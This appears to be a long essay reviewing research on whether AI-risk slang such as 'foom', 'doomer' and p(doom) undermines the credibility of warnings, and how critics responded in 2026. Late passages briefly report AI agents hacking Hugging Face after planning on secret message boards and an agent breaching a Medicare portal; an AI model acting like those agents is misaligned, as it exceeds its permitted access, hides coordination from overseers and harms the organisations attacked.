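The closest test is a pilot study by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied how the public responds to the vocabulary of effective altruism. It showed about 1,400 American adults one of two descriptions of work on AI risk, chosen at random. The moderate description was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The more controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that could cause human extinction. People then rated how much they liked a movement that promoted giving resources to the cause they had read about.

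Across the study's eight causes, people generally preferred the moderate descriptions over the controversial ones. The difference was large for factory farming and for the welfare of possible digital minds, but Rethink Priorities doesn't list AI risk among the large differences. There was no difference for pandemic preparedness, even though the controversial description mentioned man-made diseases that could destroy humanity, so mentioning a threat to humanity doesn't always put people off. The two AI descriptions differ in more than the word "extinction", since only one mentions regulation. Neither contains slang.

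Many people will endorse a blunt warning. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26 per cent disagreed. The most common objection, mentioned by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other problems matter more, and better vocabulary would do little to answer it.

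*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. But the test compared topics rather than wording, and a message's potential to mobilise people is different from its credibility. Somebody can believe a warning about extinction and still be more likely to write to a politician about their child's use of chatbots.

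Critics often say that extinction warnings do harm even when people believe them, because they draw attention away from what AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

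The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. There was only weak evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which just missed significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

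This is good evidence against the distraction argument, at least over the few minutes a survey lasts. It also suggests that people don't simply laugh at the idea of an AI catastrophe when they read about it in sober newspaper prose. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't test headlines that said "foom", or ask readers what they thought of the writers.

The most recent evidence comes from focus groups. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that the firm had planned to start with people's present concerns about AI and then move on to catastrophic risks, but found that it needed a real example of harm to make those risks plausible. In the second round, it told participants about the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed to its own AI agents. Participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film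 in which lorries attack people.

Engagious thinks its script may have encouraged this by openly acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The firm introduced that acknowledgement in the same round as the incident, so it can't be sure how much each contributed. Still, these people found the danger more plausible after hearing of a real case, even while comparing it to films. This fits the advice of those who would rather admit the strangeness than hide it. The result also suggests that giving up the shoggoth wouldn't stop audiences from thinking of fictional monsters.

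### Why hard words put readers off

There is much more research on jargon, though mostly on technical terms like "laparoscopy". *Don't dumb it down*, a study of jargon in COVID-19 messages, defines jargon to include both technical terms and the "characteristic idiom of a special activity or group". "Foom" fits the second part of that definition.

The best-known experiment is reported in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019). In it, 650 Americans read three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Half read versions with ten jargon terms in each paragraph, and the rest read plain equivalents. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) gives an example. Where the jargon version said that a surgical robot works through "motion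 scaling and tremor reduction", the plain version said that programming makes its movements "more precise and less shaky".

People who read the version with jargon rated it 4.57 out of 7 for ease of reading, while those who read the plain version rated it 5.27. The difference is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. Bullock and colleagues also offered a random half of the participants definitions that appeared when they moved the mouse over an underlined term, but these made no detectable difference to how easy people found the text. This suggests that explaining "foom" each time it is used may not make a text easier to read, although an explanation in the sentence itself may help more than a pop-up that readers can ignore.

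Bullock and colleagues explain the harm through processing fluency, which is how easy or hard information feels to take in. A reader who struggles with a paragraph feels mildly uncomfortable and blames the subject instead of the words. The reader then looks for objections, resents the attempt to persuade, and comes to see the technology as riskier and support it less.

The later steps are weaker than the first. Moving from jargon to plain language made reading 0.73 points easier in the model for perceived risk. Each extra point of ease went with 0.30 points less resistance to the message, and each point of resistance went with 0.51 points more perceived risk. The indirect effect of plain language on perceived risk is therefore

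0.73 × (−0.30) × 0.51 ≈ −0.11

on a seven-point scale. The corresponding increase in support for the technologies was 0.08. Bullock and colleagues call these effects large because the whole model explains about a fifth of the variation in people's answers, but much of that variation may have nothing to do with jargon. They also acknowledge that they measured the steps too close together to be sure that one caused the next.

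In the experiment, jargon made people see more danger in the technologies, because things that are hard to understand feel unsafe. This result is hard to apply to AI warnings, which are meant to make readers see danger. Jargon might make AI seem more frightening but the warning itself less convincing, and nobody has measured which effect would be stronger.

"Foom" may not be hard to process. *Nomen est omen*, which argues for a new name for "antimicrobial resistance", reports that short, pronounceable and often repeated words generally feel easy to process, and that this ease affects how familiar, likeable and risky something seems. "Foom" has one syllable and is easy to say, but most people have never heard it. If its easy sound matters more than its unfamiliarity, the likely problem is that it makes a catastrophe sound too harmless. "Recursive self-improvement" is closer to the words Bullock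 and colleagues tested, although a cautious speaker might use it instead of "foom".

The amount of jargon also matters, because ten technical terms in three sentences are tiring to read, whereas a memo might use "foom" only once. The paragraphs had no named author, so the experiment couldn't show whether jargon makes people think less of the person using it. One of the eight questions about resistance asked whether the messages were credible, but Bullock and colleagues report only the combined score.

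A second paper, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, uses more answers from the same 650 people, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. It reports that jargon affected how far readers identified with the scientific community, which in turn affected how interested in science they said they were. Again, definitions didn't remove the difficulty. Shulman, one of the paper's co-authors, told Ohio State that difficult words are "a signal that tells people that they don't belong."

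This explanation fits slang better than the one about reading difficulty. A reader can easily pronounce "foom" and still realise that the author is writing for friends. Similarly, insiders used the early shoggoth drawings to recognise each other. But the participants in Shulman's experiment felt excluded from science, which most people respect. Someone who feels excluded from an online group of AI enthusiasts might conclude that the group is odd rather than that they themselves are ignorant.

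### When jargon makes an author look clever

Jargon can also impress people. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants to find out when. They first tested circular explanations. Asked why some sweets give off sparks when crushed, a participant might read that crushing the sweet can produce visible light, which explains nothing. Other participants read jargon about charged leptons colliding and releasing electromagnetic waves, either added to the plain text or in place of it. Cruz and Lombrozo repeated the test with complete explanations that described each step between cause and effect.

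| Explanation | Use of jargon | Change in satisfaction | Change in comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added to plain text | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Circular | Replaced plain text | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Complete | Added to plain text | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |
| Complete | Replaced plain text | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Jargon made bad explanations more satisfying, but it either had no effect on good ones or made them less satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. They found the same benefit with invented words such as "dryholysis", so participants can't have learned anything from the terms. When participants had to write their own explanation, their satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points on the rating scale.

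These results help to explain why Bullock and colleagues found only harm from jargon, since they had substituted it for plain words in paragraphs that already made sense. The results also suggest that jargon is most useful to an author whose argument is missing a step. "The AI will undergo recursive self-improvement, so we will lose control of it" doesn't explain why the first event would lead to the second, but a listener may assume that the long phrase supplies the reason. "The AI will foom, so we will lose control of it" is missing the same step. Unlike "dryholysis", which sounds scientific, "foom" sounds like a word from a comic, so it would probably do less to hide a weak argument. That might make the speaker less credible, but it would be better for the listener.

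Cruz and Lombrozo also found that jargon made the source seem more expert, whether the explanation was circular or complete. But *From complexity to clarity* cites evidence that people think scientists are more intelligent when they use simple words like "job" instead of "occupation". Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, tested 1,192 people and found that avoiding jargon made the author seem to have more integrity and benevolence.

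These findings are compatible if people judge knowledge and honesty separately. "Occupation" is also just a longer word for a job and doesn't suggest special training. An author who writes "recursive self-improvement" may seem both more expert and less trustworthy. "Foom" could reduce trust without making the speaker sound like an expert, if it excludes outsiders as jargon does, but this is a guess that would need an experiment to test.

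### Two names for one cause

Rethink Priorities also tested how a cause's name affects the way people rate it. It divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One rated several names without explanation, another rated descriptions without names, and the third saw both. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description, which mentioned pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology.

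People in all three groups liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" relatively well. When names were shown without a description, it came just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving", while "existential security" did rather poorly. "Longtermism", the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, was unpopular with or without a description.

Most of the names, but not longtermism, got higher ratings with a description than on their own, apparently because more people gave a neutral answer when they weren't sure what a name meant. "Foom" might also get higher ratings with an explanation, for the same reason. In Bullock and colleagues' study, definitions seem to have raised support for the technologies by about 0.22 points, even though they didn't make the text feel easier to read.

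The result for "longtermism" is less encouraging, since describing the idea didn't make it popular. This suggests that people disliked the idea as well as the word. If people also dislike the claim that AI could suddenly outgrow human control, renaming it won't help much either. But Rethink Priorities asked how much people liked things, and people can believe a danger is real without liking it.

Rethink Priorities also let people bet on the results in six prediction markets, and the favourite won in only two of them. Traders wrongly expected the British public to prefer "effective giving" to "AI safety". They were never very confident, giving the favourites a 60 to 72 per cent chance, so this wasn't a serious failure. But it should make people cautious about predicting, from long experience of their own forum, which words outsiders will find ridiculous.

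### Labels for people

A cause can agree to change its name, but others chose the label "doomer", and people who dislike it can adopt it, reject it or ignore it. The standard research on adoption is *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky and colleagues, 2013), which reports ten experiments. In the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, volunteers thought of a slur against a group they belonged to. Half then recalled a time when their group had power, and half a time when it was powerless. Those who had thought about power were more willing to apply the slur to themselves.

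In later experiments, people felt more powerful after using a derogatory label for themselves, and observers saw them and their group as more powerful too. Both the people using the label and the observers came to see it as less negative. Galinsky and colleagues argue that an insult shows one group's power to name another, and that a member of the insulted group who uses the word first takes away some of that power. They found the effect only for derogatory labels, not for neutral descriptions such as "woman".

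Their experiments on how the label felt to its target were small. Two of them averaged about 74 participants and found effects of 0.52 to 0.65 standard deviations, according to *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets* (Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues, 2023). Bianchi and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 158 gay men. They asked each man to recall a time when he had used an anti-gay insult for himself, when another gay man had used one for him, or when a straight man had.

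On a scale where 7 is most negative, the men rated the insult at 4.33 when they had used it themselves, 3.93 when another gay man had, and 6.25 when a straight man had. The first two ratings were 1.19 and 1.45 standard deviations below the third, which are very large differences. The men felt most powerful when they had used the word themselves. But each group was remembering different events, and a friend's teasing differs from a stranger's abuse in many ways besides the speaker's sexuality. The experiment confirms that the same insult can feel very different depending on who says it. It is weaker evidence that using the word for oneself makes it hurt less when an enemy says it later.

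People worried about AI mostly want others to believe them, and adopting the label may make that less likely. *I am, I am not* (Cheng, Whitson and Wang, 2025) compared people who reclaim a slur with people who reject it, in seven studies described in Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026). In one, participants imagined seeing a post in which a Latino man said he either was or was not what a slur called him. In another, participants believed they were chatting online with a woman called Minji, whose blog title either reclaimed or rejected an anti-Asian slur. They then decided whether she should lead the next task.

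Observers thought a slur less negative after someone had reclaimed it, but they also found that person less likeable, less deserving of a job or promotion, and were significantly less willing to let that person lead. They judged people who rejected the slur less harshly, but rejecting it did less to make it seem less negative. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with an invented slur for an invented ethnic group, so the pattern doesn't depend on a particular word's history. The backlash came mainly from observers who most strongly believed that existing social hierarchies are fair, and the researchers think those observers felt threatened.

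On this evidence, people like Liron Shapira, who call themselves AI doomers, might make the word less insulting for everyone else while making themselves less persuasive. However, "doomer" differs greatly from an ethnic slur, because it refers to a belief that a person can give up, and some of the people it covers are powerful. Many people also use it simply as a description, and Galinsky and colleagues found no benefit in adopting descriptive labels. Observers who admire the AI industry might be hostile to Shapira, as defenders of existing hierarchies were to Minji, but they may already have discounted his warnings.

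None of these researchers asked whether a label makes people doubt what someone says about the world. Minji's blog title had nothing to do with her qualifications for leading a task, whereas "doomer" describes the opinion the audience has to assess. A simple experiment would be to introduce the same interview with Geoffrey Hinton as a conversation with either an "AI doomer" or an "AI safety researcher", then ask people how much they believed him.

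### An experiment that could test "foom"

A similar experiment on "foom" would be straightforward but rather expensive. Everyone would read the same short warning, from the same named author, that once AI can design better AI, its ability might rise from human level to far beyond it within months, and people might lose control. One group would read that researchers call this "foom", another that they call it an "intelligence explosion", and a third would be given no name for it. All three versions would need the same explanation, or the third group would know more than the others about what the author was claiming.

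After reading, people would say whether they found the author credible. It would be sensible to ask about the author's prudence as well. Researchers connected with the Annenberg Public Policy Center used a more detailed scale for judging scientists, which covers credibility, prudence, bias, self-correction and benefit. They found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because of doubts about their prudence, and a silly word might well make those doubts worse.

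Suppose 50 per cent of those who read "intelligence explosion" find the author credible, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 45 per cent among those who read "foom". By convention, they would accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the word makes no difference, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The second figure is the experiment's power. The number of people in each group is then

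n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.50 × 0.50) + (0.45 × 0.55)] / (0.50 − 0.45)²

n = 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups' answers. With 1,560 people in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so an observed gap must be at least 3.5 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, the researchers would observe a gap of at least 3.5 points about four times in five.

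| People who find the author credible | Number needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 40% | about 380 |
| Falls from 50% to 45% | about 1,560 |
| Falls from 50% to 48% | about 9,790 |

Three groups of 1,560 would require 4,680 people. Comparing every pair of groups while keeping the overall risk of a false positive near 5 per cent would require about 2,080 per group, or 6,250 in total. That total is larger than the sample in any one of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, but smaller than all three combined. A study with 700 people per group, like Rethink Priorities' test of AI descriptions, could reliably detect only falls of about 7.5 points or more.

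If the "foom" group trusted the author less, the reason could be that the word is too silly or just that it is too new. To help tell which, the researchers could give a fourth group a dull invented name, such as "type 2 transition". If readers trusted the author less with "foom" than with the dull name, silliness would be the likelier explanation. "Intelligence explosion" isn't a neutral comparison, because both words are familiar and "explosion" is alarming. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) similarly suggests that software may sound less advanced when it is called an "automated system" than when it is called "artificial intelligence".

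The group shown no name might also do well for the wrong reason. According to *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, people who read easy versions of medical arguments agreed with them more, were more confident in their own judgement and were less inclined to consult an expert. An author who gains credibility by writing plainly hasn't necessarily helped readers judge the claim. The researchers could check this by adding a flawed version of the warning and testing whether plain language helps people notice the flaw.

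*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment whose main conditions vary whether a packet of reading describes AI in human terms. One extra group reads articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI. This is a useful precaution because similar answers from all the groups might only mean that a single short text can't change people's minds. If even the articles about danger didn't shift people's views, the method would probably be too insensitive to detect the effect of a few words.

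Even a clear result would explain only part of how a word leads people to dismiss a warning. The researchers would show everybody "foom" and measure what readers think of the author rather than what they do next, although counting clicks on a link to further information would give some idea of that. They also couldn't tell whether years of slang have given the whole community a reputation that one well-written article can't repair.

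The result would also tell us little about the shoggoth, because none of these experiments on jargon tested a cartoon, and the paragraphs in Bullock and colleagues' study had no pictures. The labels on the labelled version of the shoggoth might put people off as jargon does, but measuring the effect of the drawing itself would require a separate experiment.

Policymakers are even harder to study. The United States Congress has only 535 members. Even if all of them took part in an experiment with two groups, it could reliably detect only a fall in credibility of about 12 points or more.

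## What critics of AI-risk warnings object to: the words or the claims

Experiments on how strangers react to a word can't show what real critics of AI-risk warnings dislike, but the critics explained this themselves in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The following weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him, while President Trump rejected the idea.

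This section samples four critics. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, published *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) in Quillette in September and *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) there in November. The science writer Philip Ball wrote *We're all going to die, but not from AI* for Prospect, and Natasha Lennard wrote *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) for The Intercept. The newsletter Dossier ran two articles attacking the campaign for a slowdown. Alexander's reply to Pinker and David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in The Nation, take the other side.

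An objection is about wording if the critic complains about a word or phrase, about claims if the critic disputes what the speakers claim about AI, about motives if the critic says the speakers stand to gain, and about associates if the critic uses the speakers' movement or social circle to discredit them. The table counts only prominent objections. A critic can appear in several rows, and Dossier's two articles count as one critic.

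| Objection to | Critics who make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 1 of 4 (Dossier) | "Safety" is an "exceptionally elastic label" |
| Claims | 3 of 4 (Pinker, Ball, Dossier) | Most doomer scenarios are "preposterous" (Pinker) |
| Motives | 3 of 4 (Ball, Lennard, Dossier) | Talk of extinction is "highly convenient" for the industry (Lennard) |
| Associates | 1 of 4 (Dossier) | "Doomer cult members in San Francisco" |

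The one clear complaint about wording concerns "safety", a respectable word. The newsletter Dossier accepts that it can mean preventing real harms, but warns that it can also mean deciding which opinions an AI may express. Dossier also puts "pace" in sarcastic quotation marks, although Amodei presumably chose the word because it sounded moderate. These examples suggest that readers who distrust a speaker can be suspicious of even mild words.

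The table doesn't count Ball or Lennard as objecting to wording, because changing the vocabulary would satisfy neither of them, but both decisions are debatable. Ball says the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the probabilities. He means that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists treat its employees as the natural experts, though "framing" can also suggest wording. Lennard complains of "millenarian narratives" with theological overtones, but she could say the same of an extinction warning in plain official prose. Counting both critics under wording would raise that row to three.

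### Objections to motives

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026) describes the most common accusations about motive. One is that companies call their products dangerous to advertise them, since an AI capable of killing everyone would also seem capable of doing a firm's paperwork. Another is that they want to distract people from harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that they want rules only large companies can afford to follow.

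Lennard calls the executives' warnings a distraction and points out that they came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their experiments that headlines about extinction made readers care less about immediate harms. But Lennard is mainly worried about what powerful people choose to discuss, which a survey of readers can't test.

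Alexander answers that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei had no job in the technology industry.

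This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere. It doesn't show that his proposals are fair to smaller companies, because a sincere person can favour a rule that happens to help his own business. The evidence from 2013 also helps critics who distrust Amodei because of the people he mixes with, since it shows that he was already debating strategy with Yudkowsky then.

### Pinker and Alexander

The Pinker–Alexander exchange began on 20 September, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" often enough, and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later because he thought such debates reward zingers and don't help anyone find the truth. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, but wrote that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stood by "preposterous", giving the paperclip maximiser as his first example.

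This distinction is fair, but Pinker's phrase for the ideas he rejects, "doomer scenarios", names them after the people who believe them. He has also criticized the people themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that the people worried about AI shared a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

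Alexander listed the attacks that he thought Pinker had made or helped to spread, including claims that people feared AI because they were male, that their unconventional lifestyles made them untrustworthy, and that others should laugh them out of the room. The list is partisan, and Pinker disputes it. But although Alexander was trying to recall every unfair thing anybody had said, he didn't mention mockery of the community's slang.

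In his reply, Alexander promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and attack his honour afterwards. Pinker's first argument was that doomer scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

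Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever one thinks of the word "intelligent". He cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He also recalled a 2017 spoof paper that used the same reasoning about size. Although a cruise ship is bigger than a person, the paper argued that machines could never be larger than people, because an object may be long but thin, or wide but hollow.

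The joke works well against the idea that "more intelligent" is meaningless, but it doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments. An AI much cleverer than any chemist might still have to wait for a reaction to finish. If enough of its research required such waiting, a rise in intelligence that would otherwise take days could take years. This is a serious argument about whether a foom is possible, and it doesn't depend on the word "foom".

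According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese summary of Pinker's first letter, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful engineering with independent oversight and human control. Amodei's proposals include outside evaluators working inside the companies, so the two men may disagree less about what to do next than about extinction. Pinker seems to have changed his mind on these points because of the models' performance and the companies' behaviour, since Alexander and his friends had not become much more tactful.

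Pinker's November essay begins with a scene from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors. Pinker notes that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the year its authors thought most likely when they published it. The scene takes place in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the date of some earlier stage. Pinker is right that the scenario is startlingly specific, and rewriting it in formal language would not change the events it describes.

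### Saying "doomer" while arguing about something else

Dossier uses "doomer" about a dozen times in its article on the slowdown campaign. It mainly argues that small competitors couldn't afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants, which would leave Anthropic and OpenAI with a cartel. That could be true whether the chance of extinction is 50 per cent or zero. Dossier also objects to money from effective altruists, much as David Sacks did a year earlier.

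The newsletter's other article divides doomers into hardcore believers and corporate ones, with Anthropic in the second group. It concedes that most people working in the field are sincere. Here "doomer" means roughly "someone who wants to decide who may build AI", which differs from all the definitions Ruby collected. Readers could replace it with "supporters of strict licensing" without changing the argument.

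Quillette published another example two days before Pinker's letter. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal shows a mundane danger, and that AI companies are making it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". He objects to the companies' priorities and uses "doom" only to name what he thinks distracts them.

The other side has labels too. The Nation's headline uses "AI Risk Deniers", the phrase that a LessWrong commenter had imagined critics complaining about.

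For a larger sample to compare with the four critics, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to gather more than 10,000 tweets by critics of AI safety and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluation organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. The first three attack a group, with "doomer" forming part of the insult in the first, and the fourth is about policy.

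Johnston chose accounts that were spreading this message and thinks the AI industry was behind much of it, so his collection isn't a fair sample of sceptics. Keyword searches also find only what the researcher thought to look for. But the collection makes it less likely that attacks on associates are peculiar to Dossier.

### When outsiders do notice the vocabulary

Outsiders single out p(doom) more readily than any other piece of AI-risk slang. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal calls it a "nerdy" way of expressing the probability that machines will doom the human species, and tells readers how to pronounce it. Singal describes himself as "pretty worried" about AI and gives money to effective altruist causes. After briefly explaining the term and teasing it a little, he carries on with the argument.

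Less friendly writers also object to the claims, not just the words. GZERO Media jokes that "The p(doom) crowd needs a new parenthetical," but only after complaining that Coxon, when pressed for details, offered just a vague story about a synthetic virus or a hacking spree. It expects AI to cause crises but not the end of civilisation, and suspects AI companies of promoting themselves before they sell shares to the public.

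The clearest objection to the word itself comes from The Spectator (2025), which called p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific" way to express the strength of a belief. This is a stronger criticism than calling the term nerdy, because it suggests that the notation makes a guess look like a measurement. Some people who worry about AI have made a similar complaint. The Spectator passage also introduces Yudkowsky as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, so even here it's hard to tell whether the word or the man did more to lower the writer's opinion.

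Singal thinks too many people judge the warnings by the social circles of those who are worried. He calls this the "Weirdo Argument", and admits that the polyamory and sex parties in some rationalist circles will put off an average person who has just heard about AI safety. His main example is a New York Times column by the computer scientist Cal Newport. According to Singal, Newport argued that leading figures in AI may sound apocalyptic without having seen evidence the public hasn't, because rationalists always talk about AI that way.

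Newport's point is better than the label suggests. If a group uses the same alarmed language every year, outsiders learn little from its alarm in any particular year. This repetition may damage credibility more than any other habit of speech, whether or not the words sound silly. But the point applies only to tone, so it is no reason to ignore evidence such as a hacked website or a survey of academics outside the rationalist community.

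The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* comes closest to admitting that community lore has affected a reader's judgement. Its author cannot forget, while reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that it comes from the "community of nerds" behind Roko's Basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. The essay then argues at length that the book's predictions make sense only if machines become conscious, an argument that readers can judge without knowing about the Basilisk.

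Comparisons with science fiction don't seem to depend on insider language either. Paris Marx writes in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that the idea that a superintelligence might turn on its creators sounds like a blockbuster plot. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the AI expert Jerry Kaplan told Mounk that extinction by AI was "a made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because of films and the entertainment industry.

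### The critics who never write

The four critics were hand-picked, and two were probably easy to find because they were quarrelling with somebody famous. A different selection could change every row of the table. A more serious problem is that people who dismiss a subject because of its vocabulary rarely write an article saying so, and just stop reading instead. An editor who thinks "foom" is childish may reject a pitch, and an equally irritated critic would still prefer to publish a reason that sounds better.

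The warnings of that autumn also contained little slang for critics to object to. The lines journalists quoted from Coxon's thread are in ordinary English, apart from "self-improving superintelligence", and Amodei's slogan was "pace the frontier". The critics' reactions are therefore fairly good evidence that a warning in plain language can still draw strong objections. They're much weaker evidence that slang does no harm, since hardly any of the critics were responding to a slangy warning.

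### How "superintelligence" became an official word

A term's standing can change greatly with the people who use it, as "superintelligence" shows. When Amodei joined Yudkowsky's discussion in 2013, few people were interested in machines far cleverer than humans. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the following year. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

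Four days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios and Reuters reported that the United States said both sides had agreed to the term, while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. In its own statement, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

Some researchers were using "intelligence explosion" in technical papers the same year, but a president can do more than a journal to make a term sound normal. The White House accord had a much duller name. A Fortune article linked in the show notes for Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* calls the companies' promise the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

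Trump's use of "super intelligence" doesn't mean he accepts the warning. Johnston reports that in the same month Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". The term can sound like a prize that America should win, so a politician who wants faster AI development has reason to like it. If officials approve of the term for that reason, it may become less useful to the people who first used it as a warning.

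The success of "superintelligence" is also weak evidence about the other terms, because its meaning was always easy to work out from its parts and, unlike "foom", it never sounded cartoonish. The term has become respectable but still draws criticism. Pinker's first argument, written the day after the announcement about China, attacked the idea of superintelligence.

### Why people paid attention in September

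Johnston counted 173 million views of Coxon's thread within about two and a half weeks. He also cites polling by Blue Rose Research, which suggests that the importance people attached to AI rose more in one week than in the previous year. Ball found the reaction odd, because a junior researcher had said what Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had been saying for years.

One explanation is that Coxon was an insider who gave something up. Zvi writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that quitting a major AI company while raising the alarm is a tactic that "Obviously Works". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars, which would make his warning hard to dismiss as advertising. Eminence alone can't be the explanation, because Geoffrey Hinton, a far more distinguished scientist, had already left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.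 Amodei, Altman and Musk may have kept the story going, but they spoke up after it had started.

Futrelle instead relies on events, describing the summer's reports of misbehaving AI agents as a series of cockroaches. The first, in late July, was OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The fuller investigation in August found that the agents had planned the attack on secret message boards. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Futrelle says the investigators' report reads like science fiction. He takes this as a reason to be frightened, whereas Marx makes the same comparison to urge caution about the industry's claims.

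But the attack didn't persuade everybody. Kaplan knew about it and still considered extinction about as worrying as an alien landing. Korman thought a similar breach showed the need for better ordinary security. Public attention also jumped most about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when Coxon resigned. Perhaps the incidents made his warning believable but weren't enough by themselves to make people listen.

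The wording could have helped too. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" is almost exactly what *Stop talking about p(doom)* recommended saying to the public, though nothing suggests he got it there. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent, which is a p(doom), though not described with that term. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god."

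But plain warnings weren't new. The one-sentence statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in 2023 used the word "extinction", and Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The best-known warnings had been blunt for at least three years, so bluntness alone can't explain why the response changed in a single week. Blunt wording may still have been necessary, and a thread about the risk of foom might have been ignored.

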